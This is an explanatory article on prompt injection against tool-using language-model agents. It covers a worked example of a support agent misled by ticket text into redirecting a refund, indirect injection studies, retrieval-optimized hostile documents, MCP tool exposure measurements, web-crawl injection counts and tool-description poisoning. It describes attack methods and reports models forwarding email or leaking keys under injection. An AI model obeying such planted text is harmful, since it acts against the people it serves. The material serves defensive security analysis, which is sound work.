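# Prompt-injection and permission-boundary attacks on tool-using language model agents

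## Agents, tools and the permission boundary

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a language model. The attacker writes text that the model will read, worded to make it follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of the people it works for. An agent is a language model running in a loop in which the model proposes actions, other software carries them out, and the model reads the results. Prompt injection can therefore cause an agent to make a payment or leak a file, while in a plain chatbot it usually causes a bad answer.

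Those actions go through tools. A tool is ordinary software, such as a database query or a payment service, that someone has described to the model in text. The harness is the program around the model. It builds the text that the model reads (the context) and runs the tools. A tool call is the model's structured request to run a named tool with particular arguments, and the tool output is whatever the tool returns. Some tools only fetch information, while side-effecting tools change something or send something out. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that appeared between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard by which servers offer tools to agents. A growing share of these tools take actions.

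### One turn of the loop

Suppose a small online shop has a support agent with four tools. Its read_ticket tool returns the text of a customer's complaint, lookup_order returns the record of a purchase, send_email sends a message, and issue_refund(order, account, amount) pays money out. The staff give the agent its tasks, but any customer can write a ticket, so a stranger can give text of their choosing to a model that can propose payments.

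Suppose a member of staff asks the agent to deal with ticket 318. One turn then runs as follows.

1. The harness assembles the context from the shop's standing instructions, the descriptions of the four tools and the staff member's request.
2. The model generates a tool call, read_ticket(318). Nothing has yet happened outside the model; the call is only text in an agreed format.
3. Software outside the model decides whether the call may run.
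4. The harness runs the tool.
5. The harness adds the output, here a complaint about a broken lamp, to the context, and the model generates again.

Later turns might bring a call to lookup_order, then a refund, then an email to the customer. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the model's part of this as

*aₜ* ~ *f*( · | *p*, *Trₜ₋₁*, *Mₜ*)

Here *f* is the model, *aₜ* is the action it produces at step *t*, and *p* is the user's request. *Trₜ₋₁* is the trajectory, the list of all earlier actions and their outputs. *Mₜ* is memory, which in this notation also holds the standing instructions. Running the action changes the outside world from state *Eₜ₋₁* to *Eₜ* and yields a new observation: (*Eₜ*, *obsₜ*) = *h*(*Eₜ₋₁*, *aₜ*).

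The notation shows that the ticket's text enters the trajectory as soon as the agent reads it and stays there, so it can influence the refund two steps later as well as the next call. It also shows that the function *h* accepts any action, so if the shop wants a check between the model's proposal and the payment, somebody has to build one.

### Instructions and data in one sequence

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, was told to translate a passage and instead followed an instruction inside it. A day later, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" for the technique in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, though the phrase had already appeared in a tweet that May. To explain why it worked, he pointed to how developers were building applications on the model. They added the user's text to the end of their own instruction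 and sent the model the combined string.

The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an attack on databases. A careless program builds a database command by joining strings, and an attacker enters a "user name" that contains a command of its own. Parameterized queries prevent this by sending the command and the value separately, so the database never treats the value as a command. Willison hoped that language models might one day also accept instructions and data separately. In April 2023 he added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture of language models. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has since drawn a similar contrast with SQL injection.

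A model has only one input, a sequence of tokens, which are short chunks of text. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how the standing instructions, the user's questions, the retrieved documents and the model's own earlier reasoning all arrive in a single stream. Developers try to separate them with roles. The harness puts markers around each stretch of text to label it as system (the operator's standing instructions), user, assistant (the model's own output) or tool. Training then teaches the model an order of privilege among these roles. System text outranks user text, and the model should treat tool text as information rather than as instructions. In the shop, the refund policy has the system role, the request to deal with ticket 318 has the user role, and the complaint about the lamp has the tool role.

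Models track these labels imperfectly. Ye and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, on identical passages inside different role markers, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the marker. When they ran the probes on text whose style suggested one role while its marker gave another, the probes' output mostly followed the style. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the measured role confusion was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest.

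The markers may still have some effect. In a separate test with a hostile webpage, an ordinary injected command succeeded in 0–2% of trials on every model except a small open-weight one, where it succeeded in 26%. But a model can refuse such a command either because it recognizes the text as tool output or because it saw similar attacks in training. Ye and colleagues think that current models rely heavily on memory of past attacks, which would help little against an unfamiliar kind of attack. In either case, a role marker only changes how likely the model is to follow a piece of text and cannot itself stop a tool call.

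### The permission boundary

The permission boundary is the point between a proposed tool call and its execution where software or a person decides whether to allow or block the call. Surapani and colleagues write that "the model proposes", and argue that a system should treat the model's output as one input to the decision and never as the decision itself. Their reason is that models are unreliable judges of what they are allowed to do, not that they are malicious.

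The decision has to rest on somebody's authority. Much of the field's vocabulary still comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and so as the unit of accountability. For the shop's agent, the principals include the member of staff who asked for help and the shop itself, which set the refund policy. The customer's request for a refund doesn't authorize one.

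Suppose a customer paid £48 for a lamp, order 5521, from an account that the shop has on record. After reading the ticket, the model proposes a call that would refund £48 for order 5521 to a different account, whose number appears only in the ticket.

Capability gating determines in advance which tools an agent can call. The shop allowed issue_refund when it set the agent up, because refunds are part of support work, so the call passes this check. Per-call authorization determines whether this call, with these argument values, is allowed for this principal now. It checks that the order belongs to the customer who wrote the ticket, that £48 is no more than the price, and that the refund goes to the account that paid, unless someone with the power to redirect a refund has approved the change. The call fails the last check because it names a different account without that approval.

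Gating is crude, but it is hard to bypass by persuading the model. If the shop had wanted an agent only to draft replies, it could have left issue_refund off the list, and then no wording in any ticket could have made the harness run it. Per-call authorization is finer, but somebody has to write the rules, and the rules need facts from a source that the attacker can't write to. Checking an account number against the one in the ticket, for example, gives no protection, because the attacker can write the ticket.

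Ordinary credentials don't supply these facts. OAuth, a common standard for letting one program act on a user's behalf, expresses permissions as scopes such as "may send email", and Surapani and colleagues note that such a scope records neither the recipient nor the task. They describe a tool call by seven things that a decision may need: the chain of principals behind it, the operation, the target, the arguments, the scope of what those principals delegated, the time or session, and evidence of where the relevant content came from (its provenance). They offer the list as a shared vocabulary, not a formal model, but it shows what the shop could overlook. The chain of principals for the bad refund is valid, since a real employee started a real session with the real agent, and only the provenance of the account number reveals the attack.

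*Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* reproduces the original wording of two older design principles that apply here. Least privilege means that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job needs, which is a reason to keep an agent's tool list short. Complete mediation means that the system must check every access to every object for authority, which is a reason to check each refund rather than approve the agent once for all refunds.

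### The confused deputy

A system can check every access and still test the wrong condition. The standard example comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), a three-page account of an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory that also held the company's billing records. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics about its own use, and the engineers gave it a licence to write files in the system directory so that it could save them. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for his debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the licence, and the compiler wrote over the billing records.

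Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects each one. Blocking the compiler from writing in other people's directories would stop users who have good reasons to send output there. Blocking it from the system directory would stop users who have legitimate access to that directory. Protecting the billing file by name would leave out the other sensitive files in the same directory, as well as those added later. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written and became wrong when the engineers added the licence. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it then had authority from two sources, its user and its licence, and no way to specify which to use for a given file.

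Tymshare first added a system call with which a program could choose between its two authorities, and soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy's own remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to an object. Under that scheme the user hands the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of a name, and a user with no access to the billing file has no ticket to hand over. ("Capability gating" uses the word more loosely, for the list of tools that an agent can call.)

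The shop's agent is in much the same position as the compiler. It holds the shop's authority to pay refunds and takes in text from customers, and an account number in a ticket plays the same role as the file name at Tymshare. The operating system there checked the compiler's authority when it needed to check the user's, and a refund service that checks only that the support agent is calling makes the same mistake. The agent is more vulnerable in one respect, because text in its context can also influence which tool the model calls. Tymshare's user could choose the name of a file, but the program's code fixed what it would write and when.

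### Injection, jailbreaking and plain overreach

The first public cases of prompt injection were direct injections, in which a user of an application enters instructions that conflict with those of its developers. On 15 September 2022, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any tweet about remote work. Willison records that people quickly got it to reveal its instructions and to say it would overthrow the president if he did not support remote work.

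In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which an adversary other than the user plants instructions in material that an application is likely to retrieve. They tested these attacks mainly on a mock chat application running on GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model. The application had tools for searching, opening web addresses, reading and sending email, reading an address book, and storing notes. The tools returned content that the researchers had prepared, and the application could not reach any real system.

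In one demonstration by Greshake and colleagues, the model read a hostile email, looked up the user's contacts and forwarded the message to them. In another, it saved part of the injected text in its notes. After the researchers reset the session, the model behaved normally until the user asked it to read the notes, which triggered the injection again. The researchers also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, through a browser sidebar that could read the page the user had open. Text hidden from human visitors steered the assistant, often for the rest of the conversation, and prompts that Bing Chat's filter blocked when a user typed them got past it when they were on a page. GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, was harder to manipulate, and the injections had much less effect inside larger programs. These qualitative demonstrations on systems from early 2023 show that the attack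 was possible but give little evidence of how often it would work.

Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, though the terms are often used interchangeably, as Willison (2024) complained in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. By his definitions, which *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes, prompt injection attacks an application that combines a developer's trusted prompt with someone else's untrusted text, and an attack that doesn't involve this combination isn't prompt injection. Jailbreaking tries to subvert the safety filters in the model itself.

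Siu and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks from direct injections by what the attacker wants. A jailbreak seeks something the model should refuse to anyone, such as help with a biological weapon. A direct injection seeks something that could be proper for someone else to request. In their example, a customer tells a support agent to ignore its instructions and explain the company's pricing algorithm, which an internal auditor might legitimately ask for. A model can therefore resist every jailbreak and still be vulnerable to injection, because safety training doesn't teach it to refuse acts that aren't harmful, such as refunding £48.

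Not every instruction in outside content is an attack. A recipe may include an instruction to set the oven to a certain temperature, and the user wants the agent to follow it. Siu and colleagues therefore count an instruction as indirect injection only when it comes from an unauthenticated source and leads to an action that does not serve the user's task. This distinction is hard to apply to support tickets, because almost every ticket contains a request and the agent's job is to act on some of those requests.

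Finally, an agent can exceed its task without any attacker. Siu and colleagues imagine a cooking assistant that has to find a recipe and order the ingredients. The recipe recommends a certain brand of pan, and the assistant adds a new skillet to the basket, though nobody told it to. The shop's agent might likewise issue a refund when the staff member had only asked it to answer the customer's question. A per-call check can stop that refund too, because it evaluates the call regardless of why the model proposed it. But a test that counts such mistakes as successful injections will overstate what the attacker achieved.

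### What an adversary can control or exploit

An outsider who wants the shop's money can attack the agent through the content returned by a tool that works correctly. When a customer ticket contains malicious instructions, read_ticket returns them to the model word for word, as its specification requires. The attacker needs access only to the form that every customer uses.

An attacker can also use a tool's definition to reach the model. The harness puts each tool's name, description and argument format in the context so that the model can choose among the tools. The model therefore reads text from whoever wrote the definition before any tool has run. Surapani and colleagues include in their threat model a tool provider who misrepresents a tool in these fields. If the shop installs a parcel-tracking tool from an outside supplier, the supplier's text enters the context of an agent that can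 also call issue_refund.

An attacker can also exploit a flaw in a tool's code that makes the tool do what its specification forbids. For example, lookup_order might return other customers' records when given a malformed order number. An ordinary program could trigger that error as easily as a model could, which is one reason to treat such flaws separately from injection. Siu and colleagues group insecure tools with tools that someone has tampered with. In their example, a shopping agent places an order with proper arguments, but the corrupted tool sends the goods to the attacker's address and returns a false confirmation.

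Hostile content and hostile tool definitions influence which call the model proposes, so the shop can still refuse the refund at the permission check. A flaw in a tool's code takes effect after that check, once the shop has approved a call that may have looked harmless.

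## How an adversary controls part of a tool's output

A customer who attacks the shop through a ticket controls only the text they enter in the form. The read_ticket tool returns that text next to facts that the shop recorded itself. How much the customer can achieve depends on which parts of the result an outsider can write and whether the agent reads them.

### A ticket as a template

Suppose that read_ticket(318) returns ten fields, in this order:

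| Field | Content in ticket 318 | Who determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket number | 318 | Trusted (ticket system) |
| Time received | 3 March, 09:12 | Trusted (ticket system) |
| Customer account | C-2207 | Trusted (login system) |
| Order | 5521 | Outsider, but only from a list of the customer's own orders |
| Display name | Up to 40 characters | Outsider |
| Subject | Up to 120 characters | Outsider |
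| Message | Up to 5,000 characters | Outsider |
| Photo file name | Up to 60 characters | Outsider |
| Status | Open | Trusted (staff) |
| Staff note | "Second complaint about this lamp" | Trusted (staff) |

The programmer who wrote the tool fixed this layout. In symbols, the output is

*o* = *T*(*s₁*, …, *sₘ*, *u₁*, …, *uₙ*)

where *T* is the layout, the *s* values are trusted and the *u* values come from outsiders. The form also limits what an outsider can enter. Each *uⱼ* has to belong to a set *Uⱼ*, such as "any text of up to 120 characters" or "one of this customer's orders". An attacker has full control of the output only if they can turn *o* into any text they like. The customer has partial control, because they can choose the *u* values within those sets while *T* and the *s* values stay as they are.

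The tool is working correctly here, because staff need to read complaints in the customer's own words. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), which evaluates checks on tool calls, assumes that every tool works correctly but treats all tool output as untrusted, even when the agent had a legitimate reason to call the tool.

"Trusted" in the table means only that an outsider can't write to the field. That can stop being true, for example if an employee pastes a sentence from the customer's message into the staff note. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, count content as attacker-controlled whenever an attacker can influence it, even if a system has since stored a local copy. By that standard, the pasted sentence still counts as controlled by the customer, even though the field's name suggests that staff wrote it.

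### The same pattern in other channels

Most tools that read outside material return a similar mixture. The division in any particular product depends on its settings, but the usual pattern is this:

| Channel | What an outsider can usually write | What an outsider usually can't write |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Subject, body, attachments, sender's display name | Time of receipt, the mail server's checks on the sender, the user's folders |
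| Web page | Everything, if the attacker owns the page; otherwise perhaps a comment or review | The address that the tool requested |
| Search results | The title and excerpt of the attacker's own page | The other results and the order of the list |
| Code repository | Issues, comments, titles of proposed changes, their own profile text | Accepted code, version identifiers |
| Calendar entry | Title, description and location of an invitation | The user's own entries and replies |
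| Shared document | Comments, or passages of text if the owner allows editing | The record of revisions |

Email lets an outsider easily put a lot of text into a tool's output, since anyone who knows the address can write to it. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, notes that indirect prompt injection may be possible without any direct input from the user. For example, an agent that watches a mailbox reads new messages as they arrive.

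How much of a web page an attacker controls depends on who the attacker is. The owner can write all of it, including parts that no browser displays, while a visitor may only be able to add a comment. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found 12,075 injections. They traced 80.6% of these to the site's operator, 17.6% to people who had supplied content such as job postings, and 1.8% to users' comments.

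A search tool gives an attacker less control over its output. Unless the attacker has also influenced the ranking, their text is one short excerpt among several, although the agent may then open the page. Code repositories are more open, because many let strangers report a problem or propose a change. Zhang and colleagues found that other users could write the titles of proposed changes and the biographies on profile pages, and that tools passed both to the model.

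Tools that change something can return outside text too. Zhang and colleagues examined a workplace chat service in which a tool for editing a user group could return the group's existing description, which someone else might have written. The shop's issue_refund tool would also return outside text if its confirmation included the customer's display name. This kind of output is easy to overlook because the tool's purpose is to act and its reply looks like a formality.

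*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) lists calendar entries, web pages, emails and database fields as possible carriers of injected prompts. Some calendar services show an invitation before the user has accepted it, so a stranger's text can appear among the user's real appointments. Shared documents are the hardest to divide into fields because several people may have written one paragraph, and a tool that returns only the current text omits the record of who wrote each sentence.

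### What each limit changes

What an adversary can do depends first on the kind of field they control. A customer who can only choose an order from a list might point the agent at the wrong purchase but can't write an instruction. Zhang and colleagues call a field's capacity to express an instruction its semantic expressiveness, which is high for free text and low for an identifier or a yes-or-no value. An attack doesn't always need an instruction, though. If the refund service took the destination account from a field that customers can edit, an attacker could redirect a refund by entering an eight-digit account number.

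The length of a field also limits what an attacker can put in it. A 40-character display name is too short for an invented chain of approvals, but it can hold a short command, or the address of a page with more text if the agent has a tool that opens addresses. Zhang and colleagues class length limits as partial protection for this reason. Some tests exclude short fields. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one by the AI security company Gray Swan, which used 85 recorded agent runs and accepted an injection point only if arbitrary outsiders could reasonably reach it and it could hold text of any length. The first condition makes the test more realistic, but the second leaves out length-limited fields that an attacker could still use.

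The position of the attacker's text also limits what they can do. In ticket 318, the status and staff note come after the customer's message, so the customer can't write the last line of the output. An attacker who controlled the whole output could replace the staff note. The customer can't delete it or change the account number C-2207, but can write a passage in the message that looks like a staff note approving the refund. A program that reads the fields separately can still tell the real note from the imitation, but a model reads both in one stream. Ye and colleagues' finding that models rely largely on a passage's style suggests that the imitation may work.

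*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) describes indirect injections as passive, because the attacker plants the text but can't control whether or when an agent reads it. A customer who plants an injection in a support ticket also can't see the staff member's request, the agent's tools or the results of earlier calls, and has to guess at them. Guessing is easy in a support queue, where most requests amount to "deal with this ticket", and much harder with a general assistant. The experiments in *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) remove most of the guesswork, because the program that composes the attack can receive the user's visible task, the agent's public role, and the name and description of the tool that the attacker wants the agent to call.

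*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) considers text that an attacker submits in advance to a company's knowledge base through an ordinary channel, such as a product review or a support ticket. One such document can affect every user whose question retrieves it. The owner of a web page can also change the text after somebody has checked it, which a customer who submits a review or ticket cannot do.

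Finally, software between the outsider's field and the model may shorten or rework the text. If read_ticket returned only the first 500 characters of a message, the attacker would have to put any instructions there, where an employee would probably see them. If the tool returned only a category such as "damaged goods", no instruction would get through. A summary written by another language model is less predictable. It will often lose the attacker's exact wording, but the summarizing model reads the hostile text and may follow it.

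Web tools discard a lot of text for reasons unrelated to security. Of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues traced to site operators, 5,408 were in HTTP headers, which are technical information that a server sends with a page and a browser doesn't display. A tool that returns only the text of the page drops the headers and any injections in them.

The format of a web page also affects whether a model follows instructions injected into it. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 pages, each with a different injection, and gave them to 13 models to summarize in each of four input formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs on plain text, 1.1% on HTML, 1.1% on a structured snapshot of the rendered page and 0.2% on the raw server response. The researchers' explanation is that most of these instructions were hidden on the page, and that markup preserves signs of the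 hiding which plain text loses. Errors account for part of the difference, because HTML and raw responses were too long for some models, and 20.3% of HTML runs and 25.8% of raw-response runs failed. The snapshot results support the explanation better, because only 3.5% of those runs failed and the models still followed fewer injections than on plain text.

### Whether the agent retrieves the text at all

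This assumes that the agent reads the attacker's text. In the shop example it does, because the staff member named ticket 318. If the staff member had instead asked "what do customers say about our lamps?", the agent would have had to search thousands of tickets, and the search might never have returned the attacker's ticket.

Many search tools work with an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The tool compares the query with every document by cosine similarity,

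sim(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

and returns the *K* documents that score highest. For a query *q*, the model sees a hostile document *d* only if sim(*E*(*q*), *E*(*d*)) is greater than the *K*-th highest score among the other documents, where *E* is the embedding model. The attacker's text has to compete with whatever else the shop has on the subject.

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, measured how often search systems retrieve a hostile document. They used 11 standard collections for testing search systems, the largest with 8.8 million documents, and sampled 100 queries from each. For each query they added one hostile document and checked whether it reached the top five results. The document never reached the top five in any collection when they made no effort to match it to the query. This is not very surprising, since the hostile text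 told the model to answer "Yes" to everything and was unrelated to any of the queries. But many earlier experiments had assumed that the agent would read such text.

Chang and colleagues showed that an attacker can get hostile text retrieved. Putting a copy of the query in front of the text helped somewhat, though on one collection the text still reached the top five results only about 20% of the time. A short string of words chosen by an automated search did far better. Five to ten tokens were enough for nearly perfect retrieval in seven of the collections, and about 15 tokens usually gave more than 80% on two harder ones. In one demonstration, a user asked a general question about a common topic, and the mailbox was full of relevant messages. One planted email still led a group of agents running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to send out login keys in about 80% of trials.

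These results require an attacker who knows more than most outsiders would. The researchers prepared a separate document for each query, so the attacker must know or guess roughly what the user will ask. The attacker also has to choose the words with the right embedding model. Words chosen with one small open model reached the top five only 10% of the time when the search tool used OpenAI's model. Words chosen with OpenAI's model, however, worked on the others 74% of the time on average. Chang and colleagues suspect that a successful attacker needs some knowledge of the target's embedding model. The attacker's document also has to outrank genuine ones. On the largest collection, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity to the query of 0.75 where the attack succeeded and as much as 0.82 where it failed. A shop with many real tickets about broken lamps is therefore a somewhat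 harder target than one with a few.

### Tests that grant control of the whole output

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) states that the attacker only needs the ability to place content somewhere the agent may look, such as a web page, a document or a database record. That is enough to make an attempt. For the attempt to cause harm, several more things have to happen, and their probabilities multiply:

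P(harm) = P(read) × P(intact | read) × P(proposed | intact) × P(allowed | proposed)

The attack succeeds only if the agent reads the attacker's text, the text reaches the model in a usable form, the model proposes the harmful call, and the permission check allows it. A test that writes the attacker's text directly into a tool's output guarantees the first two conditions.

Suppose that a model proposes the harmful call in 40% of such trials and that nothing checks its calls. If agents in real use read only one planted text in ten, and half of those texts survive intact, the rate per planted text is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 2%. The test would have overstated the danger of one attempt by a factor of twenty. (The figures are invented, and a ticket that a staff member opens by number would have a much higher chance of being read.)

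Test designs differ considerably in how they give the attacker control of a tool's output. Chang and colleagues criticize set-ups in which the user asks about "the latest email" and the latest email is the hostile one, or in which the collection contains only one hostile text. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* compares two test harnesses that supposedly both give the attacker control of one output. One puts the hostile text in every tool output except the last, while the other puts it in exactly one. Bhagwatkar and colleagues complain that common benchmarks often don't model real situations, but they allow injections at the end of a tool's response, where no customer could write in ticket 318. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) stays closer to real channels and includes only 169 of 420 possible combinations of channel, technique and goal, because different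 channels allow different techniques.

Placing the text directly in the output isolates the model's behaviour, so researchers can compare models without variation from a search engine. It also approximates a real attack in which the agent opens a page the attacker owns. Those designing a defence may reasonably assume the worst, as *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* does when it treats all tool output as untrusted. But it is a mistake to read a success rate from such a test as the chance that an outsider's attack will work.

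An attack that rarely succeeds on any one attempt can still be likely to succeed if the attacker can repeat it. If each hostile ticket had a 2% chance of success, independently of the others, a customer who sent 100 tickets would have a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, chance of succeeding at least once. When a channel is free to write to, the number of attempts the shop allows can matter as much as the success rate of each.

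### Searching tool descriptions for exposure

Someone deciding whether to install a tool would like to know which of its fields outsiders can write, but often can't inspect the code. Of the 18,770 servers Zhang and colleagues counted in the official MCP registry, 3,007 (16%) offered neither source code nor a downloadable package. Testing a live service is also risky, because other people's agents might read the hostile text. The researchers therefore built MCPSEC, a program that uses only each tool's published name, ordinary-language description and argument format. They assume that these descriptions are honest, so the study doesn't cover hostile ones.

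MCPSEC works in two stages. First, a language model, GPT-5.4, guesses where each tool gets its data and how that data might reach the output. The prompt encourages it to include uncertain guesses, since a wrong guess costs less than a missed route, and ordinary code then discards guesses that don't form a complete path. In the second stage the model rates each remaining path on four conditions:

- whether the text arrives unaltered or in reduced form
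- whether an attacker can write to the source, and what access that takes
- whether the output can express an instruction
- whether anything removes hostile instructions on the way

MCPSEC flags a tool if at least one path looks exploitable, and it writes a short scenario of how the attack might go.

The researchers compiled 86 servers from a list of the hundred most popular and drew 20 of them at random. They took up to ten tools from each, 177 in total. All 20 servers were open source, so that the researchers could check the program's guesses against code it hadn't seen.

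To find which tools were exposed, researchers in one study planted a harmless marker in a source they controlled, such as the text of an issue, and called the tool to see whether the marker came back. They then replaced the marker with hostile instructions inside their own copy of the server, so that no hostile text reached a public service. A tool counted as vulnerable if outsiders could write to the source, the tool fetched that source, and the tool returned the text in a form that could still work as an instruction. The 95 tools that met this standard can deliver hostile text, but the test didn't require a model to obey it, so the study doesn't measure how often an attack through them would succeed. There is a separate dispute over whether such a tool is flawed or working as intended.

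With GPT-5.4, MCPSEC flagged 143 of the 177 tools and found 94 of the 95 confirmed cases, a recall of 98.9%. Recall alone is a weak measure here, because a program that flagged every tool would have found all 95. With two other models, MCPSEC found all 95 but flagged 154 and 164 tools. A simpler agent that the researchers built for comparison flagged 98 tools and found 81 of the confirmed cases, so MCPSEC with GPT-5.4 flagged 45 more tools and found 13 more cases.

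The study gives no false-positive rate because the other 82 flagged tools aren't confirmed to be safe. The researchers couldn't test some of them without paying for a subscription or affecting other people, and they couldn't determine whether others were safe. The closest substitute is a review of the source code, in which evaluators judged the predicted attack implausible for 35 of the 143 flagged tools (24.5%) and only partly plausible for another three. The evaluators were among the paper's authors, and before discussion two of them agreed on 83.3% of the judgments they both made.

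In many of those 38 failures, the adversary had only partial control over the output. In 24 cases the tool reduced the outside content to something like an identifier, a count or a status code, and in 22 it summarized or reformatted the content so that the attack didn't survive. Nine predictions had the wrong source. Only six failed because of effective sanitization, meaning code that filters hostile text or deliberately returns as little as possible. Some cases had more than one reason. When the evaluators ran all 143 tools with harmless inputs, 16 returned outside text word for word and 88 returned it in an altered form that could still carry an instruction. Another 20 returned only metadata, and 19 returned no outside content.

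The researchers found that 132 of the 143 flagged tools (92.3%) apply no sanitization between outside data and the model. Five had partial filtering and six had effective protection. The researchers didn't report the same figure for all 177 tools. Since MCPSEC selected the 143 partly because they seemed to lack protection, the share among MCP tools in general could be lower. The 143 also include tools that returned no outside content when the evaluators ran them, and such tools have little to sanitize. Still, the researchers confirmed 95 cases among 20 popular servers, 12 of which are maintained by the companies whose services they connect to. This is good evidence that hostile text can often reach the model. Many of the demonstrations needed only a fixed piece of text in the right field.

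### Injected text on the public web

The public web is the easiest place to check how many people actually plant hostile text. On 23 April, Google (2026) published the results of a search through monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, which hold two to three billion pages each. Its researchers first searched for familiar phrases, such as commands for a model to disregard its instructions. Most of the matches were articles and papers about prompt injection. Google's model Gemini then sorted the candidates by apparent intent, and people reviewed the results.

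Google describes six kinds of injection. Some were pranks, such as hidden text meant to change an assistant's tone. Some site owners asked assistants to include relevant context in summaries of their pages, which Google considers benign. Others tried to make assistants promote a business. Some tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. The last two kinds, which Google labels malicious, were meant to steal data or delete files. Google found few attempts at theft, and most of the destructive injections looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners and were unlikely to work.

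The post gives no counts for these groups, so readers can't work out what share of cases were pranks or search manipulation. The lack of counts also limits what they can conclude from its most repeated figure, a 32% rise between November 2025 and February 2026. That figure is the relative increase in detections in the malicious category. It doesn't measure successful attacks, and it apparently excludes pranks and search manipulation. Without a starting number, the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Google also doesn't state whether it adjusted for differences in size between the snapshots. The figure supports Google's claim of growing interest, but it doesn't show how common the attacks are.

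Khodayari and colleagues provide the missing counts, though from a different search with different categories. They processed about half of the October 2025 snapshot and looked for 3,963 phrases, then checked the matches by a mixture of rules and manual review. The 12,075 confirmed injections were on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight in every million. Two services that scan the internet for connected machines added about 3,300 more, for a total of 15,387. Sorted by purpose, with some injections in more than one group, they were as follows:

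| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by asking for junk output | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 |
| Overriding instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Manipulating reputation, including search and reviews | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

About 10% of the injections aimed at reputation or search results. The study has no category for pranks, but Google might count some of the requests for junk output as pranks. The disruption group also includes 157 injections that tried to make a system run destructive commands, which is closer to what Google labels malicious. Few people seem to have written their own injections, since 54 templates account for 95% of the cases.

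Khodayari and colleagues checked older copies of the same pages in the Internet Archive and found that 65.8% of the copies from a year earlier already contained an injection.

Both searches relied on known phrases, so they will have missed unusual wording, and Khodayari and colleagues present their count as a lower bound. Neither search could reach pages that require a login or text that a site shows only to AI agents. The data-theft attempts that Khodayari and colleagues found were mainly aimed at customer-support agents, which often have access to customer records and payments. But those agents mostly read mailboxes and ticket systems, which a crawl of the public web doesn't reach.

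## Attacks through tool names and descriptions

The model reads the definitions of its tools in every session, but it reads a customer's ticket only if the agent opens it. Suppose the shop adds a fifth tool, track_parcel(number), which a courier offers through its own MCP server. The courier now writes a few lines of text that the model reads before every task, even tasks unrelated to parcels.

### How a definition enters the context

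In MCP, the host is the application a person uses, and it opens a separate connection to each server. The courier's tool is registered as follows.

1. The host connects to the courier's server and sends a request called tools/list.
2. The server returns an entry for each tool it offers. An entry contains the tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and an input schema, which lists the arguments and their types and can describe each argument in words.
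3. The harness copies the entries into the model's context, beside those of the shop's own four tools.

MCP doesn't limit the length or content of a tool's description. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) read the code of eleven popular frameworks, the libraries developers use to build a harness. They found that all eleven pass the description to the model without checking it.

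If *s* is the shop's standing instructions, *p* the request and *D₁*, …, *D₅* the definitions, the model produces its first call as

*a₁* ~ *f*( · | *s*, *p*, *D₁*, …, *D₅*)

The courier wrote only *D₅*, but *D₅* can influence every call, not just calls to track_parcel. *MCP-38*, a taxonomy of threats to MCP systems (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), calls such text the semantic attack surface, because an attacker who can write it can change what the agent does without changing any code.

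### Instructions hidden in a description

In April 2025 the AI security company Invariant Labs described an attack it called tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains instructions for the model. The description of the courier's tool might include directions for tracking a parcel, followed by a rule that the model must first look up the customer's full order history and send it along with the parcel number. The employee who installed the tool may have seen only its name and not these instructions.

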